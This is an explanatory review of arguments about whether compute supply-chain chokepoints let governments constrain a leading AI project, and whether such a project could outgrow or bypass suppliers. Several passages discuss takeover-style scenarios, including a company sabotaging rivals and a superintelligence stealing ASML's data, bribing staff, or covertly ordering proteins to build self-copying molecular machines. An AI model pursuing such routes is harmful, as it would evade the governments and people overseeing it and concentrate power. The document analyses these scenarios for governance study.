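*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known argument that governments could use a leading AI project's dependence on outside suppliers, if it persists, to influence the project. Building AI takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free, often without the owner noticing. Compute is easier to control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated.

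Large amounts of compute take up space and use a great deal of electricity, so they are easier to detect than a new training algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs well over 100 megawatts once cooling and networking are included. The local electricity company has to know about it, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment.

An input is excludable if someone can stop others from using it. Nvidia can refuse to fill an order, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. But if an engineer takes an algorithm to a rival, the original developer has no practical way to stop the rival from using it.

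Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up what each can do, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the value of a company's ideas. Every second, an H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ of the 16-bit operations common in AI training. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows the number of chips can therefore estimate the largest training run that a site could have completed.

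Because the supply chain is concentrated, a government has fewer organisations to deal with. A regulator who wants to know where the newest AI chips are going can start with Nvidia, TSMC and a few hyperscalers instead of finding every AI developer. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use this concentration to learn who is building powerful AI, direct compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. They also warn that such controls could invade people's privacy and concentrate power.

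This control is strongest before the chips arrive, because a government needs only the seller's cooperation to block a sale. Once the chips are in the project's own building, the government could stop the project only if it had the power to search the building, shut it down or cut off its electricity.

Counting chips also becomes less informative as software improves. If software efficiency doubled every two months for a year, a site would do 64 times as much work with the same chips, and an inspector who counted them would find no change.

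### Who can use a chokepoint

A concentrated supply chain gives someone an opportunity for leverage, but doesn't determine who can use it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman study how governments turn shared economic networks against other countries in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). These networks often have a few hubs that almost everyone uses. A government with power over a hub can collect information from it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

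The main example is SWIFT, a Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finances. In 2012, under pressure from the United States, the European Union ordered SWIFT to cut off several Iranian banks. Iran depended on SWIFT, but governments with authority over SWIFT, not SWIFT itself, decided to punish Iran.

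To do this, a government needs legal authority over a hub in the network that others cannot easily avoid, and laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey. ASML can choose its customers, but the Dutch government can require an export licence. Taiwan's government has authority over most of TSMC's leading-edge factories, and South Korea's has authority over SK Hynix and Samsung. The United States has authority over Nvidia, the main makers of chip design software and the largest cloud companies, and has already used it to restrict sales to China.

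Who can put pressure on a project therefore depends on where the project is. A Chinese developer faces chokepoints controlled by the United States and countries that cooperate with it. Many of the same chokepoints are inside the United States, so Washington could use them to restrain an American developer or to make sure it gets chips before anyone else. If Washington backed the project, only the chokepoints abroad would still constrain it from outside, and the countries that host them all rely to some degree on American military support.

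Farrell and Newman expect countries that fear such pressure to look for ways around the hub or build their own. Threatening to use a chokepoint can therefore make it less useful later, though how quickly depends on how hard the hub is to replace.

Davidson and colleagues think China and the Gulf states are more likely to play a large part if AI progress needs whole new industries as well as better chips. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent extreme concentration of power.

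The effect of spreading the industry across countries would depend on how they divided the work. If three countries each controlled a different essential step, any one of them could stop production. If all three could perform every step, a project's supplies would be more secure because it could replace a lost supplier, but for the same reason no country could stop production alone.

Governments may also have power over a project that needs nothing from them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of the most advanced AI. The threat works because data centers are visible and vulnerable, whoever supplies their chips. Rivals must also notice the project in time, be able to disrupt it, and convince its leaders that they would risk retaliation to do so. A fast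 software explosion on existing chips would make it harder for rivals to notice in time.

### When suppliers need the project too

A supplier loses less by cutting off a customer when its product is scarce. If a memory maker sold 40% of its output to one AI project, refusing the project during a shortage would cost it almost nothing, because other buyers would quickly take the chips. When memory is plentiful, the same refusal could cost it 40% of its revenue. The maker's threat to cut off supply is therefore more believable during a shortage, even if the project's need for memory is the same. Memory makers can afford to refuse a customer while the present shortage lasts, but they would still need a reason to do so, and the other makers would have to refuse as well.

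The balance could shift as the economy comes to rely on AI. If Erdil and Barnett are right about broad automation, chip factories, power companies and government offices will all use AI for much of their daily work. A developer that supplies it could then become a chokepoint too. Suppose TSMC used one project's AI to run its factories and the two stopped doing business. TSMC could lose production the same day, while the project would keep receiving finished chips for about 16 weeks. The project would have little leverage if TSMC could switch to a rival's AI that was nearly as good, but if the project was far ahead, TSMC might have no adequate replacement.

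A secretive project like Hanson's UberTool would lack this protection. It sells very little, so a supplier that cut it off would lose only the project's orders, and a government that did so would face few complaints from customers. A project that sells its AI widely gives many companies and governments a reason to keep it supplied, but it also shows them how capable its systems have become.

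## The view that a project could buy or build an industrial base of its own

People who hold this view accept that a leading AI project depends on chip makers, power companies and mines, but expect the dependence to end. A project that sells its AI widely earns money, which it can spend on things it cannot make. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, describes how the dependence might end. The project would sell drugs, video games, consulting and anything else its AI can produce cheaply. It would spend the income on raw materials and labour, and use these to build robots and factories that can build more of themselves. Once it had enough of them, it would no longer need customers or their money.

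### How a lead in output grows

In his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson considers a country before turning to companies. In his growth equation, an economy's growth rate is a constant, k, times its current output, so an economy that is 50% larger grows 50% faster. Suppose the leading country produces 60, everyone else together produces 40, the two sides don't trade, and k is 0.001 per year. The leader starts out growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

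| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The leader's output becomes infinite before year 17, so the equation can only describe the period before growth reaches physical limits. Davidson also explains the widening gap in terms of time. At 3% growth, a country that produces 50% more than its rival is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path and eventually double their output every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the rival.

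If the two sides trade freely, they grow like a single economy of 100 and each keeps its share. In this example, the leader reaches 600 in year nine instead of year 15. Refusing to trade would therefore delay it by six years but give it a much larger share of the world economy later.

A leader with less than half of world output doesn't have this choice, and Davidson doubts that it could get past half by bargaining with other countries one at a time. If the talks failed, its share would shrink towards zero, so it has little leverage. This is a problem for the third view, since every AI company starts far below half. A project can get past half through trade only if its technology is so much better that it keeps most of the gains.

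Forethought thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. It now produces about a quarter, and if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 72%. The factor of eight comes from Britain's rise over the four centuries from 1500 to 1900. By Davidson's figures, the United States and its allies (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already produce 50.5% between them, so the group would fall below half if any one of them left.

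Davidson thinks a leader could end its reliance on other countries by replacing foreign suppliers one by one. Its output would grow more slowly for a while but never fall. He thinks a country might accept a few weeks of slower growth in return for lasting dominance. But the slowdown would be that short only once the economy was doubling extremely fast, and the leader would have to replace suppliers such as ASML near the beginning, when growth is slowest.

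### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion, the spread of new technology from inventors to copiers. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Forethought argues that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even a published graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can train their own models on the output of any AI that a company sells and take apart any robot they buy.

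A government could forbid such sales, but it would be stopping its own companies from making money. A sale benefits the buyer and the seller, and the rest of the world also learns from it without paying. The problem is worse because AI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American AI to direct workers in, say, German factories, so the first self-replicating robots would be largely abroad and would build the next generation there. A single American company supplying the AI might keep most of the profit, but if several competed, most of it might go to the German factory owners.

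Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power in a coup. A company has an advantage here because it can refuse any deal that would help its rivals.

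Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overstates the importance of copying. People can only take products apart at human speed, so if AI has made progress 100 times as fast, an American robot will be long out of date by the time German engineers understand it. Davidson replied that the Germans would have powerful AI too, either their own or someone else's. Kokotajlo answered that their AI would be months behind, which would matter enormously. Davidson partly conceded, estimating that a six-month lead at the pace of *AI 2027* might mean a millionfold advantage in effective compute. But he expects followers to catch up once software progress levels off, and they would still have time to copy if building factories takes years longer than that.

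A trading group that outgrew the rest of the world would also set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to start. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold the group together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. Forethought also considers how an economic lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that already produced 90% of world output could claim most of the energy in the solar system before others caught up. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of that energy.

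*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates a contest between two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The follower catches up in about a fifth of the 4,000 simulations. In about half, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in 96% of those cases better AI directly speeds up further AI progress. These percentages depend heavily on the inputs. Sytsma draws the strength of this last effect evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive by assumption in more than 60% of the simulations.

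The simulations without a self-reinforcing lead in technology are more useful here. Only 82 of them reach the 100-fold gap. In 80 of those, the leader gets there by spending its income on hardware, using the hardware to run more AI, and learning from its use. This process is close to what the third view describes, and it is the one outsiders can most easily interrupt. Sytsma has the follower restrict the leader's hardware and slow its technology once the leader is five times as rich. At medium strength, this prevents a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without a self-reinforcing lead, but in only 6% of the cases with one. The model assumes the economy makes a single good, so it does not include a specialized supplier like ASML.

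### What one company would need

Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates AI research before anyone else and protects its lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying the government or sabotaging its rivals. While this works, the company controls nearly all of the world's most capable thinking. But to produce more than half of world output, it also needs to acquire machines, buildings and infrastructure before its lead ends. Davidson puts the world's stock of these at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output, so the company cannot simply buy more than everyone else has.

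The project would have to multiply its own capital. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion in that time, which is more than everyone else has. But Davidson himself estimates that capital would take about a year to double in the period just after AI can match people at most work. At that rate, the project would need more than eight years to own more than everyone else.

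| First doubling takes | Time to reach $400 trillion at a constant pace | If the doubling time halves after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 2 years | 1 year 3 months |
| 1 year | 8 years 8 months | 5 years |
| 2 years | 17 years | 10 years |

More money at the start makes little difference. Starting with $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion would save the company only about 3.3 doublings. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* reaches a similar result for an automated sector that also receives money from outside investors. Extra investment makes growth happen sooner but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, which depends mainly on how quickly machines can make more machines.

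Davidson now thinks the calculation should start just after a software intelligence explosion. The company's success is more plausible then, because its AI would be far more capable and would have had longer to work on robots. In the revised version he finds most plausible, the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and a robot stock that doubles in a month at first and then faster. If the doublings speed up as in the table, eleven of them take five and a half months and turn the $250 billion into $512 trillion. Davidson would still bet against the company succeeding. The calculation also assumes the rest of the world stays at $400 trillion, although other companies would be buying robots too.

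### How fast machines could make more machines

In an industrial explosion, physical production grows faster and faster once machines can build more machines with little human labour. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect the explosion to begin with AI watching manual workers through cameras, telling them what to do next and reorganising their firms. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving office workers into manual jobs. The first two gains may overlap, since workers in a well-run firm already get more done.

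Robots would then gradually replace the workers, until a network of factories could make every machine it used. No single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the machines would then get smaller, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, and would eventually work at the scale of atoms.

Their estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year rests on two calculations. The first is based on American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half the value of its equipment and buildings. If all of that output were more equipment and buildings, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second assumes a $100,000 robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker. It would do $240,000 of work a year and pay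 for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would lengthen this to a year or two, and free AI labour would shorten it again to about a year. The figure is rough, and at one point Davidson and Hadshar say "a few years" instead. But Forethought treats this kind of estimate as cautious, because investors could pay for robots faster than the robots pay for themselves.

Growth would speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. They use animals to estimate the ultimate limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they think machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Flies are evidence that something with a brain can copy itself that quickly, but not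 that anything can build a chip factory at that speed. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of equipment that is slow to improve could hold back all the others. A reader of the online version, *The industrial explosion*, added that a factory running on solar panels may take longer to double than they suppose, because of the energy involved.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses better data for the early stage, taken from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating how fast an economy could grow if it put all its output into expansion. Binder finds that with robots in place of workers and no new technology, the economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing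 for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because there would be no one to staff extra factories.

Starting from today's economy would take longer. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. He is less worried about raw materials, because mining is only about 1% of output and even large price rises would change little. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

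Binder's calculation supports a fast industrial explosion much more than a breakaway company. It describes a whole economy in which every industry works towards growth. A company that owned a few of the 402 industries would have to buy from the rest, at whatever prices their owners set. Binder also thinks an automated economy could start almost anywhere, so the leader might soon have imitators. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start lets the leader grow fourfold, but the rest of the world starts with 400 times as much capital as a company with $1 trillion.

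A shortage of chips could also slow everything else down. The discussion of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argues that it wouldn't, because chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and can make up for long construction times by expanding more at once. For example, if a mine takes three years to build, an economy that doubles every year can keep up by opening eight times as many mines in each three-year round as in the last. The discussion adds that this is true of an economy already arranged for fast growth, which may be very different from today's, with its single supplier of EUV machines.

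In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could control enough mines, power plants, factories and robots to keep growing even if every human died. Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He points to Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still hadn't done so. A robot that works well can still break down too often to be worth buying.

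Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run a chip factory. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks left behind, because thousands of engineers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that chip makers would profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

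A project could stop depending on outside suppliers long before AI could do without human labor, because it could hire workers of its own. Lee agrees that AI could direct willing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks the project would need tens of millions of people, in places as scattered as the mines that supply its metals, so it would still depend on the governments there.

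### Who would keep the gains from trade

Suppliers' unwritten expertise gives them bargaining power. Davidson raised this with Kokotajlo when they discussed whether a company six months ahead of its rivals could outgrow the world. Davidson expects such a company to get further by working with ASML than by trying to replace it. The company's AI and ASML's experience could produce a much better EUV machine, but ASML might demand a large part of the profit. If the company refused, ASML could wait six months and make a deal with the next AI developer. A company that had to share its gains with every supplier in this position would probably not outgrow anyone.

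Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI would find a way around ASML. He suggests it could steal ASML's data, buy the company, bribe its staff, or pay its suppliers to sell to the AI company instead and have its own machines in less than six months. He considers ASML about the hardest case, because robots and raw materials come from many sellers who would struggle to act together.

Davidson doesn't believe hacking ASML would work, because the company keeps its secrets on machines with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. Going directly to ASML's suppliers would also take many months, because its factories contain years of those suppliers' output. He also thinks the chip industry has many near-monopolies like TSMC's, and the concentration in memory, packaging and design software supports this view. Other companies may still try to bring production in-house, as Elon Musk plans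 with his Terafab chip plant, but a delay of many months could erase a six-month lead.

ASML's position depends on having another customer to wait for. If the AI company could hold back every rival for years, for example by sabotage, ASML would gain nothing by waiting. Davidson considers this Kokotajlo's strongest argument. The AI company would also have time to replace ASML. Governments could take a share of the gains by taxing factories on their territory, whoever owns them, but Kokotajlo doubts that the money would help them much if the company refused to sell its best technology at any price. All of this assumes that nobody uses force to stop the company.

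### Molecular manufacturing as a way around suppliers

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to use molecular manufacturing, in which machines far smaller than a cell assemble products from individual atoms or molecules and can also copy themselves. He thinks it therefore wouldn't need ASML's cooperation or a long succession of factories. In his best-known illustration, the AI designs a set of proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories over the internet and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture forms crude molecular machines, which then build better ones.

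The main reason to take this view seriously is that living cells copy themselves out of common materials, some within hours, without anything from a chip factory. But Davidson and Hadshar note that bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines, and that even fruit flies cannot follow arbitrary instructions the way a computer can. Living things therefore show that very fast copying is possible, but not that something able to build whatever its owner wants could copy itself as quickly.

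A superintelligence might also need many experiments to get there. Kokotajlo imagines that it would work out most of the theory first, then run the remaining experiments in parallel in thousands of laboratories around the world. He puts the chance that it could succeed in under three months between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agrees that it is above 5%. Cotra finds it hard to rule out that tiny, partly biological machines will arrive before robots can run the economy. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades.

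Hanson's 1999 objection still applies to a limited version of the technology. If the machines could only replace factory equipment, their owner would still have to buy everything else. The objection would no longer apply if the machines could also collect their own energy, find their own materials and make their own computers, as Yudkowsky imagines.

Even then, the AI would have to start with other people's laboratories, which would be much harder to use as a chokepoint than EUV machines. Many companies make proteins and DNA to order, the AI could split its orders among them, and each order might look like ordinary research. An embargo on chips would come too late to matter if the plan worked, but if it took decades, the project would need ordinary factories and their suppliers in the meantime.

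## Whether a fixed supply of chips limits automated research

AI research requires experiments, and experiments need chips. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to find out whether it works. If experiments limit the pace of research, millions of extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and a supplier that withheld new chips would slow the research down. This would count against the software view, on which a project that stops receiving chips can make up for them with more AI researchers.

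Experiments already use most of the chips that AI companies devote to development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% went into experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a model OpenAI released.

Automated researchers run on chips, so they compete with experiments for compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that a project short of compute for experiments should run no automated researchers unless they have better ideas than its best people. This is probably too strong, because each extra copy takes few chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI could run 20 million expert-level automated researchers, give or take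 a factor of ten, if they needed no more compute than today's models. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens in doing a day's worth of research. With a tenth of those chips, OpenAI could still run two million researchers, though they would be useful only if the project could act on their ideas.

### How a fixed input caps the speed of research

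Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking done by people or AI systems. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 5 means progress five times as fast as now. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to thinking. The exponent ρ measures how well one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

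If ρ is 1, thinking and chips are interchangeable. If ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), so more thinking always helps, though each addition helps less than the one before. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and fixed compute limits the speed. With K = 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the sum inside the brackets approaches α and the speed approaches α^(1/ρ), which is 2^(1/|ρ|) when α = 0.5.

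| ρ | σ | Speed with 100 times the thinking | Speed with 10,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4 | 5 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 8 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |

The ceiling also depends on α. If companies choose their inputs sensibly, each input's weight should match its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds, the ceiling would fall from 32 to about 8 at ρ = −0.2, and from about 6 to below 3 at ρ = −0.4.

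Even a low ceiling can allow a lot of progress in a year. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months at today's speed, α is 0.5, and r, the returns to software research, is 1.2 (Forethought's adjusted estimate). Each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much research as the one before. A project that spent a year at its ceiling without new chips would make its software about 5 times as efficient at ρ = −1, 15 times at −0.4 and 110 times at −0.2. A rival that still relied on human researchers but kept receiving chips would double its software efficiency twice in that year. At the pace Epoch AI estimates for the industry, it would also have 3.3 times as many chips, so its effective compute would grow about 13-fold.

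The project without deliveries would therefore fall behind at ρ = −1, roughly keep up at −0.4 and pull far ahead at −0.2. The comparison is rough. It favours the project by assuming it reaches the ceiling, which would take unlimited thinking, and disfavours it by using an r of 1.2, which already includes some allowance for scarce compute. But it shows that fairly small differences in ρ determine whether a refusal to sell chips would hurt the project within a year.

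### An estimate borrowed from factories

Epoch AI's researchers had no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they based their version of this objection on an estimate from manufacturing. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in American factories was about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch thought a bottleneck this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

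Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, is the most detailed reply. Davidson could not tell how Epoch arrived at "less than tenfold", but he reconstructs the argument from the ceiling that ρ puts on the speed of progress. At ρ = −0.4, progress could never exceed about six times today's pace, and it would then slow as ideas became harder to find. Davidson had heard that other estimates from the wider economy ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Most of these estimates would stop an explosion early if they applied to AI research, but he doubts that they do.

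He objects that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies typically varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply the thinking in AI research by thousands or more. With α = 0.5, doubling the thinking makes research 33% faster at ρ = −1, where the speedup has a ceiling of 2, and 41% faster at ρ = 0, where it has no ceiling. An economist would have to measure output very precisely to tell the two cases apart. The objection weakens Epoch's argument but doesn't support the opposite one, because the same data would be just as poor a guide if the bottleneck were worse in AI research than in factories.

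Studies of longer periods tend to find less of a bottleneck, and a ρ of 0 describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms take years to invent methods that suit a new mix of workers and machines. Until then, a sudden influx of workers cannot do much with the existing machines. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks instead of years. That seems plausible for writing code and planning experiments, but less so if they have to test each new way of working on the same scarce chips.

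### Smarter researchers and cheaper experiments

Factory data also cover changes in the number of workers but not in their ability. Automated researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, and Davidson expects ability to matter much more in research than on a production line. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo that asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six.

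If that guess is right, better judgement can make up for a lot of compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment first doesn't need to run several more. But eight guesses about differences between people are weak evidence. An AI that chose experiments far better than the best human might save even more compute, or some results might be impossible for any researcher to predict.

If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. Davidson regards the number of experiments as the true second input to research, alongside thinking. On this account, that input grows along with the thinking even when the stock of chips is fixed, so the limit it places on research would keep rising.

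Sceptics answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, such as ones using 1% of a company's compute. These experiments grow along with the best models, and the number a project can run stays the same. Davidson thinks researchers may be able to learn enough from much smaller tests. He also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for about ten years. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

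Cunningham and colleagues cite figures that support the first part of his argument. The compute used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's supply has grown 3.3-fold. At those rates, the world's compute would be enough for 18% to 34% fewer of the largest runs each year. But the companies that do most of this research also took a growing share of the world's chips, so they may not have run fewer experiments at that scale themselves.

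The constant-elasticity formula with a negative ρ assumes that every route to better AI needs both cognitive labor and compute. Davidson thinks a project needs only one route that makes good use of abundant cognitive labor. It might write better software around an existing model, have that model create training data for its successor, or design experiments that yield more information per chip. The formula would then apply separately to each route, and the project would choose the one with the highest ρ. However, some of these routes may stop yielding improvements early, and a project that had exhausted the routes that need little compute would have to return to those that need more.

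Davidson therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He also works backwards to ρ from the maximum speed-up that extra researchers could produce. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers joining an AI company today could speed up progress by at most less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the maximum would be below 30-fold. They could make every part of the software more efficient, stop failing experiments early and find far better ideas, and most of these options have no real counterpart in a washing machine factory. His estimate is a judgement about something nobody has seen, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he thinks a sceptic could reasonably defend a much lower maximum.

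Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. For this estimate, he defines the explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, with no additional hardware. A project could make much less progress than that and still manage without new chips for a year. He and Thomas Houlden gave a 60% chance of compressing three years of progress into one, but that takes only about a 1,000-fold increase, so the two estimates are compatible.

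### Evidence from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, was the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' data. It uses 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

The analysis begins with when an explosion is possible. In the model, φ measures how past improvements affect the discovery of new ones, λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds discovery, and γ is the weight of compute in that effort. Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, and AI can replace human researchers completely.

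| If σ is | An explosion requires | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ above 1 | 1.3, so it happens |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ above 1 | 0.9, so it fades |
| Below 1 | φ above 1 | 0.5, so it fades |

If σ is below 1, an explosion would require φ to be so high that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so they think whether an explosion can happen depends mostly on σ.

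To estimate it, they look at how companies responded to changing prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. The equation they fit is:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/c)

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and employees at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This implies that if the average wage doubles relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and thinking are strong substitutes, which favours the view that a fixed supply of chips need not limit automated research.

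The other model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, defined as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

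The two models give opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. Suppose each unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest models use 1,000 times as much of it. An experiment at that scale then costs 100 times as much. If a company also buys 1,000 times as much research compute, the model that uses the price of compute makes it appear to have shifted towards the cheaper input. In the model that uses the price of experiments, the company appears to run as many experiments as before despite paying 100 times as much for each, which suggests that people cannot replace them.

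Whitfill and Wu have better data for the compute model. However, if that model were right, the result should stay the same after accounting for the size of training runs, but it changes completely. They therefore treat neither estimate as settled.

Their data on research compute are the weakest part. They took one press report, from The Information, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments by assumption, but estimating the frontier model requires data on how that number changed. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's development compute that year went into experiments, unless OpenAI counts many experimental runs as training. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the error would have little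 effect on the two estimates of σ, but if the true ratio changed over the years, assuming a constant one could distort both.

Other figures involve guesswork too. The employee counts include people who do no research, and wages come partly from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips some companies used in which years. They also treat all employees as equally able, so their results have little bearing on Davidson's argument about smarter researchers.

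Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks produce the same split. With DeepMind alone, for which they have the best wage data, σ is 2.30 in the compute model and −0.01 in the frontier model. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the compute model gives 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the boundary between substitutes and complements. With a standard error of 0.10, it could easily be 1 or slightly more. Taken at face value, 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and a ceiling of roughly 300 for α = 0.5, which is so high that it would matter only late in an explosion.

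### What the 2026 research adds

Later work has not resolved the conflict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Tadepalli does not model experiments, leaving them for future research.

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. Chan's co-authors include Davidson and Daniel Eth, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They single out uncertainty about whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If experiments must, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible.

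If experiments have to match the scale of a project's best model, more efficient algorithms would not by themselves remove the bottleneck. An improvement that halves the compute for an experiment also lets the project train a more capable model on the same chips, and the next experiments have to match that model. The project could avoid this for a while by keeping its best model equally capable and testing versions that need less and less compute. This would give it more and faster AI researchers, but not smarter ones. It could then use what it had learned in one large training run.

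Chan and colleagues see hope in small experiments whose results researchers can extrapolate to larger models. AI companies already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and more research might improve these predictions. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. How much a project can learn without new chips therefore depends on how small its experiments can be and still give reliable results.

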